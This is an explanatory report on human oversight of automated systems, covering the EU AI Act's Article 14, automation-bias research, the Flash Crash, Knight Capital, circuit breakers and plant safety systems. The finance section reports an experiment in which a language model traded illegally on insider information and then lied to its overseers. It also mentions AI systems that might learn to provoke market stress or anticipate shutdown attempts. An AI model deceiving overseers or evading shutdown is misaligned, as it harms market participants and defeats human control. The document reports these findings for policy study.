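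None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start on August 2, 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus, came into force six days earlier and postponed them. Systems that the Act lists by use now have until December 2, 2027. AI that forms part of products already subject to EU safety law, such as medical devices, has until August 2, 2028. The stated reason is that technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The Omnibus left the two main articles on oversight unchanged but weakened a supporting duty. Organisations previously had to ensure that their staff knew enough about AI, but now they must take measures to support that knowledge and need not guarantee any individual's level.

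Some systems will be exempt for longer than those dates suggest. If a provider has lawfully sold one unit of a system before the deadline, it may keep selling identical units without meeting the new duties until it significantly changes the design. Public authorities that use such older systems must comply by August 2, 2030, according to the law firm McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*. A private utility could therefore buy a controller in 2029 that never had to meet the oversight rules.

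### Which systems count as high-risk

The high-risk category includes AI intended as a safety component in running critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. The European Commission interprets this provision narrowly in its *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles*, published in May 2026. McCann FitzGerald explains that, under the draft, the system must directly protect the infrastructure from physical harm, and its operator must be a "critical entity" that a government has designated under a separate EU directive. The same software in a utility without that designation would not qualify. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded expects a final version of the guidelines by the end of 2026.

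The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure*, a list of draft examples, classes an AI pressure sensor in a water monitoring system as high-risk, along with a system that predicts sewage overflows affecting drinking water. Software that forecasts electricity demand is not high-risk. The distinction is less clear when the AI informs a human operator. A system that detects anomalies in grid data is high-risk if it supports decisions about load distribution, stability or shutdown, but another entry excludes anomaly detection whose findings an operator checks. The Commission also excludes a tool that forecasts grid imbalances. It concedes that a malfunction could mislead people and affect the grid's stability, but argues that the link between the tool and the harm is indirect. The link was just as indirect in the case of the false intelligence report about a Chinese ship.

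The financial uses on the list concern decisions about individuals. They include credit assessment, as the National Law Review notes, and pricing life and health insurance, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing. The list does not include trading algorithms, though EU market rules separately require them to have kill functions. A different chapter of the Act covers general-purpose models. Two developers of these models, Anthropic and OpenAI, reportedly face Commission investigations.

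### Article 14 in a water control room

Suppose a designated water utility uses an AI system that monitors the pressure in its mains and adjusts pumps and valves. Article 14 requires the provider to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The provider can build oversight measures into the system, specify measures for the utility to carry out, or both. The people in the control room must be able to do five things, each "as appropriate and proportionate".

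Overseers must be able to understand the system's capacities and limitations and monitor it for anomalies. The utility's overseers need to know, for example, that the model was trained on data from ten wet summers and no droughts, or that one district has too few sensors for reliable readings. They also need a display that shows what the system is doing to the valves as well as what it predicts.

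Overseers must be able to remain aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name. This is an odd thing to legislate, because the provider has to make awareness possible, but an operator can be aware of the bias and still give in to it. It is difficult to prove afterwards that someone did, because that requires knowing what an unbiased decision would have been. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) concludes that expert testimony is for now the only workable form of proof. After a main bursts, pressure records may show what the operator should have decided, but in hiring the provider and the employer may not even agree on what a fair decision is.

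The third requirement is that the operator can interpret the output correctly. If the screen shows a leak probability of 0.8, the operator needs to know whether eight in ten such warnings have turned out to be leaks or whether 0.8 is just an internal score.

The overseers must also be free to disregard, override or reverse an output, or not to use the system in a particular situation. The utility therefore needs working manual controls and staff who can still run the network with them. Reversal is not always physically possible. For example, water released from a reservoir cannot be put back once it has run out to sea.

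Finally, people must be able to intervene or halt the system with "a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that leaves it in a safe state. Switching off the pumps in a water network is not safe, because when pressure falls, dirty groundwater can seep into the pipes through cracks, and fire hydrants may run dry. A safer design would disconnect the AI and hand the pumps to an ordinary controller with fixed pressure settings. The stop button then depends on that controller, which someone has to keep in working order for years without needing it.

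The article sets no time limit for noticing a problem and intervening. If the AI shuts a large valve too quickly, the pressure wave can break a main within seconds. If it slowly drains a reservoir that holds eight hours' supply, the town has most of a working day before the water runs out. An operator who needs 20 minutes to notice, check and intervene can prevent the second accident but not the first, yet the same wording applies to both. A court might reasonably hold that "effectively" overseeing a system means being fast enough to prevent the harm, and the article does require measures to match the risks and the system's autonomy. Until a court or a standard settles the question, engineers have no required response time to design for. A mechanical limit on how fast the valve can close would prevent the first accident, and the article allows such a measure but does not specifically require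 it.

Article 26 also leaves staffing largely to deployers. They must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, but are free to organise their own resources. The article sets no minimum number of overseers and no maximum number of systems for each, and it does not require round-the-clock staffing.

The Act is more specific about remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd from camera images. A deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. EU or national law can lift this requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum, where a false match could lead to someone being detained, if it considers the check disproportionate. Under a separate rule in Article 26, police who search recorded footage for a particular suspect must request authorisation from a judge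 or a comparable authority beforehand or within 48 hours, and may not make a decision that harms someone legally based on the match alone. Two checkers also help less if both look at the same screen, as they would have at the Patriot battery.

Deployers also have to keep the system's logs for at least six months and monitor how it runs. Banks can meet the monitoring duty by following the governance rules already in financial law. A deployer with reason to think the system presents a risk must suspend its use and inform the provider and the authorities "without undue delay". After a serious incident, it must inform the provider immediately, and then the authorities. For the water utility, the duty to suspend is perhaps the strongest practical reason to maintain the fallback, because without it, obeying the law could cut off the town's water.

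AI agents fit this scheme badly. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) observes that the usual models of oversight assume a classifier whose output goes to a human. The same assumption underlies Article 14 where it refers to interpreting and overriding an "output". An agent may have taken forty actions before anyone reads a result, and by then it is more important that a human can interrupt the agent than disagree with the result.

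### Whether overseers catch errors

Researchers were testing human overseers long before the Act. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* describes 1999 aviation research by Skitka and colleagues, in which people followed automated recommendations they would not have made themselves and cross-checked less when automation was present. In 2020, researchers found that dermatologists became less accurate when an AI showed them a wrong answer. This tendency to defer to automation is real, and researchers have more recently studied how strong it is and in whom it occurs.

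The Commission's research service, the Joint Research Centre, ran an experiment close to the situation Article 14 describes, reported in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues. The researchers first had 528 members of the public add up numbers against the clock and play a game in which they could return or keep borrowed money. In the summer of 2023 they recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each professional saw 12 pairs of "applicants" drawn from the first group and chose whom to hire or lend to, and their pay depended on how one of their chosen applicants had performed. Of the professionals, 460 decided alone, 474 received recommendations from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and 477 received them from a "generic" AI that used both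 and favoured men and Germans. The researchers told this last group that relying on the AI might lead them to discriminate.

Despite the warning, the professionals followed the discriminatory AI as often as the others followed the fair one. Those who decided alone had favoured women, while those with the generic AI were biased against women and Italians. The fair AI removed the gender bias but not the nationality bias.

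Even when the AI graded one applicant two points above the other, the professionals chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. They earned no more than colleagues without AI, although consistently following either AI would have paid most of them better. Gaudeul and colleagues call this algorithm aversion, a reluctance to take a machine's advice, and say they did not observe automation bias. Article 14 warns overseers against relying too much on AI, but these overseers often overrode it and still let its discrimination through, because they did not aim their overrides at its errors. Counting overrides would therefore have made their oversight look more effective than it was.

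Only a few euros were at stake, and the participants had no training as overseers, so the result may not apply to an operator who has practised for the job. In follow-up interviews and workshops with 13 of them, participants put their employer's interests ahead of their own view of fairness and asked for better guidance on when to override. The Joint Research Centre's summary, *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (EU Policy Lab, 2025), recommends monitoring the outcomes of AI-assisted decisions and giving decision-makers data on their own performance and possible biases.

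The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with the help of AI suggestions. Participants were less likely to correct wrong suggestions when doing so took extra work, and when they had a more favourable attitude to AI. A control screen that requires one click to accept a suggestion and four to override it therefore discourages operators from overriding, and an inspector could quickly spot this.

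Expertise seems to help, though the evidence is thin. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) gathered nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine gave online workers tasks they had no stake in or knowledge of, such as judging whether a criminal would reoffend. Three of the nine gave experts a task from their own work and found much weaker evidence of bias. All four studies that found no bias had tested experts on familiar tasks. That is mildly encouraging for the water operator, but the professionals in the Joint Research Centre's experiment were also doing something close to their own jobs. They also made their 12 choices in a single exercise, whereas an operator may watch a system behave correctly for months before it fails.

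### Green's objection and the case for testing

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Ben Green (2021) argued that oversight rules can do harm even when everyone obeys them. He examined 41 policies and started from evidence that people can't perform the oversight such policies assign to them. If that is right, the rules reassure the public without protecting anyone. For example, an agency can defend using a faulty benefits algorithm because a caseworker reviews its decisions, although it could never defend letting the algorithm run alone. The caseworker who signs a wrongful refusal also becomes the obvious person to blame, even if the vendor chose the training data and the agency decided that one person would review 60 files a day.

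The AI Act is less exposed to this than a rule that relies on human review alone. Article 14 directs oversight in particular at risks that persist after a system has met the Act's other requirements, such as those on data quality and accuracy, so a provider can't lawfully substitute a human reviewer for a sound system. The worry about blame applies more strongly, because Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to particular people, who are the obvious ones to question first after an accident. Tracing, in Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's sense, then leads to a person who may never have been in a position to understand how the system fails.

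Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using it at all under Green's proposal, and show empirical support for the kind of oversight it plans. The public would then review that justification through a democratic process, and the agency could proceed only if the public approved.

A water utility could produce such evidence by planting unannounced faults in a simulator and recording how many its operators catch, how quickly, and how often they override the AI when it is right. A team that misses one fault in ten would still catch all 30 of 30 planted faults about 4% of the time (0.9³⁰ ≈ 0.04), so a perfect score on 30 faults is fair evidence of a miss rate below 10%. Britain's safety regulator credits an operator who answers a basic alarm with roughly this reliability. Showing a miss rate below 1% with similar confidence takes about 300 faults without a miss.

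Under European law, such trials can run in regulatory sandboxes, which are supervised environments for testing AI before sale. Each member state must have at least one in operation by August 2, 2027, alone or jointly with other states. The Omnibus also lets more providers test high-risk systems in real conditions before selling them. But Article 14 does not require anyone to measure whether the overseers catch errors.

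Testing answers Green's claim about human ability fairly well, because it replaces a general doubt with a measured rate at which one team catches one system's faults. Much of its value comes from failed tests, which can show a utility, before the system goes live, that its operators are too slow for a particular fault and that it needs an automatic limit. A good result is weaker evidence than a bad one, because testers can plant only the faults they have thought of, people concentrate harder in a trial, and the next software update may change how the system fails. In hiring or lending, the testers would first have to agree on which decisions were wrong.

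Testing could even make the problem of blame worse. An operator who caught all 30 test faults and then missed a real one would look negligent, although the real one may have resembled none of the 30. The test result protects the operator only if organisations that approve a system with a known miss rate must answer for the misses. The public approval Green proposes would partly achieve this for government agencies, because officials would have openly accepted the miss rate. Private banks and water companies face no such vote, and the AI Act does not create one.

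## Financial markets: automatic halts and trading kill switches

The AI Act's high-risk list doesn't include trading algorithms, but exchanges and brokers have long experience stopping machines that are faster than their supervisors. A trading program can send and cancel hundreds of orders while a trader reads one line on a screen, so regulators never required a person to approve each order. People set limits in advance, and computers enforce them. Many of these limits took their present form after two American failures, the Flash Crash of May 6, 2010 and Knight Capital's runaway trading on August 1, 2012. Both involved programs that followed simple fixed rules, not AI in today's sense, and people still couldn't keep up with them.

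### The Flash Crash

On the afternoon of May 6, 2010, American share prices collapsed and largely recovered within about half an hour. Staff of the two market regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), traced the crash to the E-mini, a futures contract that tracks the S&P 500 index of large American companies. The CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* collects their findings.

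At 2:32 p.m. New York time, a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect shares it owned against a fall. Its program aimed to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, "without regard to price or time". High-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second and seldom hold a position for long, bought many of the contracts and soon began reselling them to one another. *The Flash Crash*, a study by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues of E-mini trades from that day and the three days before, found that high-frequency traders and slower market makers together never held more than 6,000 contracts net, less than a tenth of what the fund wanted to sell.

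Contracts that the fast traders passed back and forth still counted as volume, so the fund's program sold faster as trading increased, even though the number of willing buyers was shrinking.

| New York time | Event |
|---|---|
| 2:32 | The fund's program starts selling |
| 2:41–2:44 | Fast traders begin selling the contracts they have bought, and the price falls about 3% |
| 2:45:13–2:45:27 | Fast traders trade more than 27,000 contracts but add only about 200 to their holdings |
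| 2:45:28 | Buy orders cover fewer than 1,050 contracts, under 1% of the morning's level, and the exchange's computer pauses trading |
| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes and the price steadies |
| 3:08 | The E-mini is almost back to its level before the fall |

No machine in this sequence malfunctioned. Kirilenko and colleagues found that the fast traders' pattern of trading did not change when prices fell, so a supervisor at one of their firms might have seen nothing odd in how its program behaved. American prosecutors later argued that a trader in London, Navinder Sarao, had added to the imbalance with large orders he meant to cancel. In 2016 he pleaded guilty to fraud and to placing such orders, but how much those orders contributed to the crash is still disputed.

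### Why five seconds were enough

The pause came from Stop Logic, a function at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange, which runs the E-mini market. Many investors give an exchange stop orders, which are instructions to sell once the price falls to a chosen level. When few buyers remain, each such sale can push the price low enough to trigger another. Stop Logic pauses trading when such a chain would carry the price outside a set range, which for the E-mini was six index points.

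CME Group, which owns the exchange, testified that the price had just dropped 12.75 points in about half a second and that the gap between the best buying and selling prices had widened to 6.5 points. During the pause, traders could enter, change and cancel orders, but no trades took place. The exchange then restarted trading with its daily opening auction, which gathers the waiting orders and finds one price for them. When trading reopened, the gap was back to a quarter of a point, and the price then rose more than 40 points.

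The pause worked because the market was only briefly short of buyers and there was no new reason to think American companies were worth less. Buyers needed only a moment to return, and in an auction they did not have to fear that a faster trader would exploit an outdated price. It also helped that all E-mini trading took place on one exchange, so no one could keep selling the contract elsewhere. The fund's program resumed selling after the pause, but by then there were enough buyers.

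Individual shares had no such common pause. Many firms that normally quoted prices for them had their own safety stops, which tripped automatically so that staff could assess the situation. This was prudent for each firm, but together the stops removed buyers just when sellers needed them. Some sell orders met only placeholder bids, and shares in the consulting company Accenture sold for one cent. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades took place at prices at least 60% above or below their 2:40 levels. The exchanges later cancelled these trades, but smaller price moves did not qualify, so an investor who had sold at half price bore the loss.

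By the timing test, the fund had over 13 minutes to stop its program before the pause. Nobody did, and because the program was following its instructions, no error message would have prompted anyone to. The final plunge left only half a second, in which a supervisor at the exchange could hardly have noticed it, let alone decided whether to close the market. Cancelling trades afterwards was a human override that worked, because it reversed some of the harm.

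### Knight Capital

Knight Capital was a broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in American listed shares. The SEC's order *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes how Knight lost more than $460 million after installing software incorrectly. Knight accepted the order without admitting or denying most of its findings.

In late July 2012, Knight was updating the router that sent its orders to exchanges. The new code was meant to replace an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003 but never deleted. It also reused the marker that had once switched Power Peg on. A technician copied the new code to only seven of the eight servers, and Knight had no rule requiring a colleague to check the work.

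Power Peg split a customer's order into smaller ones and sent them out until a counter showed the whole order was complete. In 2005, Knight had moved that counter to another part of the program without testing Power Peg again. When the market opened at 9:30 on August 1, orders carrying the reused marker reached the eighth server and triggered the old function, which no longer stopped when an order was complete. The router turned 212 customer orders into over four million trades in 154 stocks in about 45 minutes. Knight ended up with unwanted positions of roughly $3.5 billion in shares it had bought and $3.15 billion in shares it had sold without owning them.

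Knight had an early warning. From about 8:01 a.m., an internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. Nobody used them to diagnose the problem after the market opened.

Senior staff noticed at the opening that a large position was building in an internal account. The account had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected it to anything that could stop orders. The monitoring screen did not show limits, sent no automatic alerts, and lagged when trading was heavy. Knight's positions grew by an average of about $2.5 million a second, so an automatic stop at the limit would have triggered almost immediately.

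The technology team searched for the fault while the router kept trading. Because the trouble had started on the new code's first day, they removed that code from the seven servers where it worked. Undoing the latest change is a standard repair and often the right one, but here it left the old function on all eight servers. Marked orders kept arriving, so the seven servers that had been working began to fail in the same way as the eighth.

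The team had to know what was wrong to choose the right repair, but could disconnect the router knowing only that it was trading wildly. The SEC concluded that Knight should have given its technicians clear instructions in advance on when to take a faulty system off the market. Without them, a technician would have had to decide alone whether to cut customers off from the market during its busiest minutes.

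The loss averaged about $10 million a minute. If it had built up evenly, disconnecting the system after five minutes would have limited it to around $50 million. Detection was quick and disconnection could have been too, so nearly all of the response time was spent deciding what to do. Even a prompt stop would have left Knight with unwanted shares, because stopping new orders does not reverse completed trades. Knight needed a $400 million rescue from investors within days and merged with a rival the following year.

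### Who sets the limits and who restarts trading

When Knight failed, the SEC already had a rule meant to prevent this kind of accident. The market access rule, adopted in November 2010, requires brokers to block orders that exceed preset credit or capital limits or that look erroneous or duplicated. Each broker chooses its own limits, and its chief executive must certify every year that the controls comply with the rule.

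In its first compliance review, Knight listed its existing controls and confirmed that they worked, but did not consider what would happen if the router malfunctioned. In October 2011, the firm had lost nearly $7.5 million when a trading desk mistakenly used test data in the live market, and it fixed little beyond that fault. The chief executive then certified only that the firm had "processes" for complying, without noticing that this differed from certifying that it complied. Knight paid $12 million to settle the case, the SEC's first enforcement action under the rule (SEC, 2013).

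European rules deal with the same danger in more detail. Under Delegated Regulation 2017/589, which has applied since January 2018, firms that trade by algorithm must limit the price, value and volume of orders and the number of messages they send. They need monitoring that raises an alert within five seconds. They must also have a "kill functionality" that can immediately cancel any or all of their unexecuted orders on every venue. Compliance staff must at all times have access to it or be able to reach someone who does. Another provision, which would have caught Knight's fault directly, requires the trading system to switch off automatically after a preset number of repeated executions and stay off until a designated employee turns it back on.

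Exchanges have separate circuit breakers for whole markets and single shares. *Stock market circuit breakers*, an SEC guide for investors, sets out the American thresholds. A fall of 7% or 13% in the S&P 500 from the previous day's close halts all share trading for 15 minutes, unless it comes at or after 3:25 p.m. A fall of 20% ends trading for the day. In 2010 the first threshold was a 10% fall in the Dow Jones index. The Flash Crash that year did not quite reach it, and a fall of that size after 2:30 p.m. would not have halted trading anyway. The S&P 500 fell more than 8% at its lowest that afternoon, so today's 7% threshold would have halted the market.

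A stock may trade only within a band around its average price over the previous five minutes. For most large companies, the band is 5% either way during most of the day. If the price reaches the edge of the band and does not move back within 15 seconds, trading in the stock pauses for five minutes.

| Mechanism | Who sets the limit | What triggers it | How trading restarts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halt of the whole US market | Exchanges, with SEC approval | S&P 500 down 7%, 13% or 20% | By auction after 15 minutes, or the next trading day after a 20% fall |
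| Pause in one US share | Exchanges, with SEC approval | Price at the edge of its band for 15 seconds | By auction on the share's home exchange after five minutes |
| Broker's limits under the market access rule | The broker | An order above a preset limit, or one that looks wrong | The broker corrects the order or changes the limit |
| EU limit on repeated executions | The trading firm | A preset number of repetitions | A designated employee switches the system back on |
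| EU kill functionality | The trading firm | A person's decision | The firm decides |

Exchange halts normally end on a timetable, whereas a firm's own stop usually lasts until a person lifts it. This makes sense because a falling market may need only time for buyers to return. A program that has repeated the same action thousands of times probably has a fault, which will recur if someone restarts the program without examining it.

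Automatic halts are now fairly common. Morris's *Wall Street circuit breakers* (2020) reports that on March 9, 2020, as the pandemic spread, a 7% fall halted trading on Wall Street after less than five minutes. Seoul's market halted even faster on November 6, 2026. The Korea Times' *Trading of KOSPI stocks suspended amid tech sell-off* (2026) reports that the main index fell more than 8% within three minutes of the opening, and that the 20-minute halt was the tenth of the year.

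South Korea also has a narrower tool, the "sidecar", which suspends program trading for five minutes while other trading continues. It also applies to sharp rises, when a main index future stays up at least 5% for a minute, according to The Korea Times' *KRX activates buy-side sidecar for KOSPI on sharp rise* (2026). On November 6, the exchange used the sidecar against selling at 9:34, shortly after the halt ended, according to Xinhua's *S. Korean stocks plunge over 8 pct amid tech sell-offs* (2026). Investors were reacting to a fall in American technology shares and to fears of new rules for AI data centres. This gave them a reason to stay away that buyers in 2010 did not have, and a pause could not remove it.

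### The magnet effect

A predictable trading halt may lead investors to sell sooner. If the index is down 6% and trading halts at 7%, an investor may sell at once for fear of being locked in, and enough such sales will trigger the halt. Economists call this the magnet effect. The finance scholar Avanidhar Subrahmanyam set out a theory of it in 1994, in which the prospect of a halt leads traders to trade earlier and makes prices more volatile.

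China's experience in January 2016 is the usual evidence that circuit breakers can speed up a sell-off. Under its new rule, whose thresholds are listed in HowStuffWorks' *What Causes Stock Market Trading to Halt?*, a 5% move in the CSI 300 index stopped trading for 15 minutes and a 7% move closed the market for the day. Share prices fell through both thresholds on January 4, the rule's first trading day. On January 7, they fell 5% within 15 minutes of the opening, and the decline reached 7% only a minute or two after trading resumed. The market closed for the day before 10 a.m. The regulator suspended the rule that evening, blaming a magnet effect and concluding that the rule had done more harm than good.

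Defenders of halts reply that China chose poor thresholds. Only two percentage points separated the pause from the closure, so anyone still holding shares after the pause had good reason to rush to sell. The American thresholds are six and seven points apart, and crossing the first one triggers only a short break. The American exchanges reviewed the four market-wide halts of March 2020 and found no significant magnet effect, although they were reviewing a system they run themselves.

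It is also hard to tell how much of the selling in China the rule caused. Investors were worried about a weakening currency and the approaching end of a ban on share sales by large shareholders. Chinese shares lost more than a fifth of their value in January, and most of the month's trading days came after the rule's suspension. But the speed of the second fall on January 7 is hard to explain without the threshold. There is therefore a strong case against placing two thresholds close together, but a much weaker one against halts in general.

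Trading programs that learn from past data could make the problem worse, since they might learn to sell as the market nears a threshold. Exchanges could keep thresholds secret, but investors would then have to plan without knowing when they might be unable to trade.

### AI agents that trade, pay and lend

So far, few financial firms seem to let AI make important decisions alone. In a survey published by the Bank of England and Britain's Financial Conduct Authority in November 2024, 75% of firms used AI. Of the uses they reported, 55% involved some automated decision-making, but only 2% were fully autonomous. Those figures predate most of today's agents, and nobody has a good current count. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators from the major economies, reported in October 2025 that many authorities were still at an early stage of monitoring how firms use AI.

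The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned in April 2025 that firms relying on similar models might take the same positions and then sell together. It added that an autonomous model might learn that market stress is profitable and act to make it more likely. In December 2025, FINRA, which supervises American brokers, listed the risks of AI agents that act without human approval, exceed the authority their users meant to give them, or take so many steps that nobody can reconstruct their decisions. A committee of the British parliament called in January 2026 for stress tests designed around AI.

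A written instruction may not be enough to stop an AI from trading illegally. *How central banks can meet the financial stability challenges* (Danielsson and Uthemann, 2025) describes a 2024 experiment in which Scheurer and colleagues told a language model to obey securities law and maximise profits, then gave it private information. The model traded on the information illegally and lied to its overseers about it. A limit on the size of its orders would have capped the amount at stake without relying on the model's honesty, though the trading would still have been illegal.

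Payment companies are already building such limits for shopping agents. Visa and Mastercard both announced systems for agent payments in April 2025, and Google published a protocol for them that September. Under Google's protocol, a customer who will not be present for a purchase signs a digital mandate beforehand, stating what the agent may buy and under what conditions, such as a maximum price. The mandate resembles a broker's order limit. It doesn't ensure that the agent chooses sensibly, but the customer knows in advance the most the agent can spend.

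Lending usually leaves more time. If a bank's agent wrongly approves 500 loans overnight, the bank loses no money until it pays them out. Staff who checked a sample the next morning, before releasing the payments, would catch a systematic error. A bank that advertises instant loans gives up that time and has to rely on automatic caps.

### When a crisis takes minutes

Limits on individual agents can't prevent a crisis in which many firms' systems each reasonably decide to sell. Jon Danielsson, an economist at the London School of Economics, and Andreas Uthemann of the Bank of Canada argue that AI could make such a crisis unfold in minutes or hours instead of days or weeks.

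Their argument starts from the choice a bank faces when a serious shock hits. It can stay, which means doing nothing or buying what others are selling in panic, or it can run, which means selling risky assets and withdrawing money from others. If the shock will pass, staying is more profitable. If a crisis is coming, the first bank to run gets the best prices and the last may go bankrupt. Each bank's best choice therefore depends on what it expects the others to do.

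AI would speed up this choice and also make banks more likely to choose alike. Developing the best systems is expensive, so many institutions will buy theirs from a few suppliers, and systems trained on similar data tend to produce similar risk estimates. When the systems all rate a shock as harmless, the institutions absorb it quickly and the market looks calmer than before, but when they rate it as harmful, the institutions all sell at once. Danielsson and Uthemann warn that central banks may see years of smaller fluctuations and decide that AI makes markets safer. In a game-theoretic model from a related paper by the two (Danielsson 2024), AI also amplifies existing weaknesses, including high debt and shortages of cash.

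No AI-driven banking crisis has yet tested this theoretical argument. But bank runs are already fast when people can withdraw money on their phones. On March 9, 2023, customers of Silicon Valley Bank in California withdrew $42 billion. By the next morning, when regulators closed the bank, they had asked for about $100 billion more. The bank had struggled to move assets to the Federal Reserve in time to borrow against them.

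Switching the AI off would be a poor response to a crisis of this kind. Danielsson (2025) points out in *AI and financial stability* that a traditional circuit breaker suspends trading, whereas a bank may depend on AI to function. If AI decides which payments a bank makes and when, stopping it could leave other banks waiting for money they need that afternoon. Many AI systems at different institutions would also be interacting, and they might anticipate a shutdown attempt.

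Danielsson and Uthemann therefore want central banks to commit in advance to emergency lending that starts without human intervention when market indicators cross set thresholds. Banks could borrow cash or securities, and the central bank might extend the offer to other large firms in important markets. It would decide beforehand which assets to accept as collateral and how large a "haircut" to apply. With a haircut of 20%, a bank that pledges bonds worth $100 million can borrow $80 million, so the central bank is covered even if the bonds lose a fifth of their value.

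The promise of fast support could help prevent a run before anyone borrows, because the banks' systems have less reason to run if they treat that support as certain. But if they predict that officials will spend a day in meetings, running early may be the better choice. Danielsson and Uthemann therefore argue that keeping a human in the loop for crisis lending might make a crisis more likely.

Firms can also abuse a known trigger. A firm that wants cheap central bank money might try to push an indicator over the threshold, much as nervous sellers can bring on a trading halt. Strict collateral terms and a high interest rate would make this less tempting. They would also limit the damage from a false alarm, since a short loan against good collateral is far easier to undo than widespread forced sales.

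Under this scheme, people would still choose the indicators, the thresholds, the eligible borrowers and the terms. Danielsson and Uthemann also propose direct links through which a central bank's AI could query the banks' systems about how they would react to hypothetical shocks. Officials could use the answers to find the level of stress at which many banks would start selling. After the first hours, people would have to decide whether to extend the loans, and whether a borrower is short of cash or is insolvent and should close.

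Officials would give up more control under another proposal in the same paper, which would let the central bank's own AI choose how to intervene. They can read a fixed threshold in advance and debate it in public, but they can't do that with a response a model works out during the crisis. Danielsson and Uthemann expect central banks will probably need both kinds of facility.

A central bank would also have to decide whether officials may block automatic lending after it is triggered. A veto would let them stop loans set off by faulty data, but banks' systems would account for the possibility of a veto, and the promise of lending would reassure banks less. As a compromise, the central bank could release a limited first round of loans automatically and require a vote for any more. The size of that round would determine how much time officials had to vote.

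## Power grids, industrial plants and driverless cars: when operators cannot act in time

Engineers who run power grids and chemical plants have long used a division of work much like the one Danielsson and Uthemann propose for crisis lending, in which fixed thresholds trigger the first response and people act later. Normally, automatic controllers make small corrections, such as opening a cooling valve slightly when a tank runs warm. Control room operators set the controllers' targets, watch for trends, answer alarms and plan the next few hours. When a measurement reaches a dangerous level, separate protective equipment acts without waiting for the operators, often in less than a second.

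### How a plant shuts itself down

Chemical engineers call this protective equipment a safety instrumented system. Suppose a reactor runs at 10 bar and its vessel could burst at 20 (all figures here are invented). An ordinary control computer reads the pressure and adjusts the cooling water. If the cooling fails, an alarm sounds at 12 bar and the operator has a few minutes to respond. If the pressure reaches 14 bar anyway, the safety system stops the reaction.

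The safety system has three pressure sensors of its own, which the control computer does not use. A logic unit compares each reading with the limit and trips when at least two of the three exceed it, so one broken sensor can neither cause a mistaken shutdown nor prevent a necessary one. To trip, the unit cuts the current that holds a valve open against a spring. The spring then closes the valve and stops the flow of chemicals into the reactor. A power cut or a severed cable also closes the valve, so the closed position is a fail-safe state, the safe condition that equipment returns to when something breaks. The valve stays closed until a person has checked the plant and reset the system.

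The main weakness is hidden faults. A valve that hasn't moved for a year may have stuck without anyone noticing until an emergency. Suppose such faults occur at a rate of 0.02 a year and staff test the system once a year. A fault lasts half a year on average before a test reveals it, so the system is out of order about 0.02 × 0.5 = 1% of the time and would fail in roughly one emergency in a hundred. British guidance is to assume that an operator answering a basic alarm will fail at least one time in ten.

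Engineers keep the logic unit simple so that they can check it fully. Three sensors that each read above or below the limit can produce only eight combinations, and an engineer can check every one. Nobody can check a neural network with hundreds of inputs that way. An AI model might reasonably run the cooling valve, since the safety system is there to limit the harm if the model errs, but it would be a poor replacement for the logic unit.

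The separation has to extend to the computer network. In 2017, attackers reached the safety controllers of a Saudi petrochemical plant through its engineering computers and installed their own code. A key switch on the controllers can block such changes, but someone had left it in the position that allows them. An error in the attackers' code made the controllers shut the plant down safely. An AI agent with access to such computers could in principle make the same kind of change.

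### Cutting off some customers to save the rest

Power grids have a more disruptive kind of protection called load shedding, which automatically cuts off blocks of customers. European grids run at 50 hertz, or cycles per second. When a large power station fails, the remaining generators slow down as they take on its load, and the frequency falls. If it falls too far, generators disconnect to avoid damage, which makes the shortage worse. Load shedding is meant to stop this by making cuts at preset frequencies. Spain first disconnects the pumps that fill hydroelectric reservoirs, at 49.5 and 49.3 hertz, and then six blocks of customers between 49 and 48 hertz. Planners choose the blocks and their order long in advance, and operators don't approve the cuts when they happen.

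In several countries, these schemes have lately cut off less demand than planners expected, according to *Review of the Iberian Peninsula incident investigation* (2026) by EPRI, a research institute for the electricity industry. Solar panels are one likely reason. A sunny suburb may be sending power to the grid at noon, so disconnecting it removes supply as well as demand.

### The Iberian blackout

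On April 28, 2025, at 12:33 p.m., mainland Spain and Portugal lost all power. AI did not cause the blackout, but the investigators' precise timeline shows how long operators have to act in a fast failure. ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, set up a panel of 49 experts to investigate. Its *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (March 2026) describes the blackout as the first in Europe caused by excessive voltage.

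Voltage depends partly on reactive power, which flows back and forth between lines and equipment without doing useful work. A surplus raises the voltage. Lightly loaded lines produce reactive power, and operators can absorb it by connecting large coils called shunt reactors.

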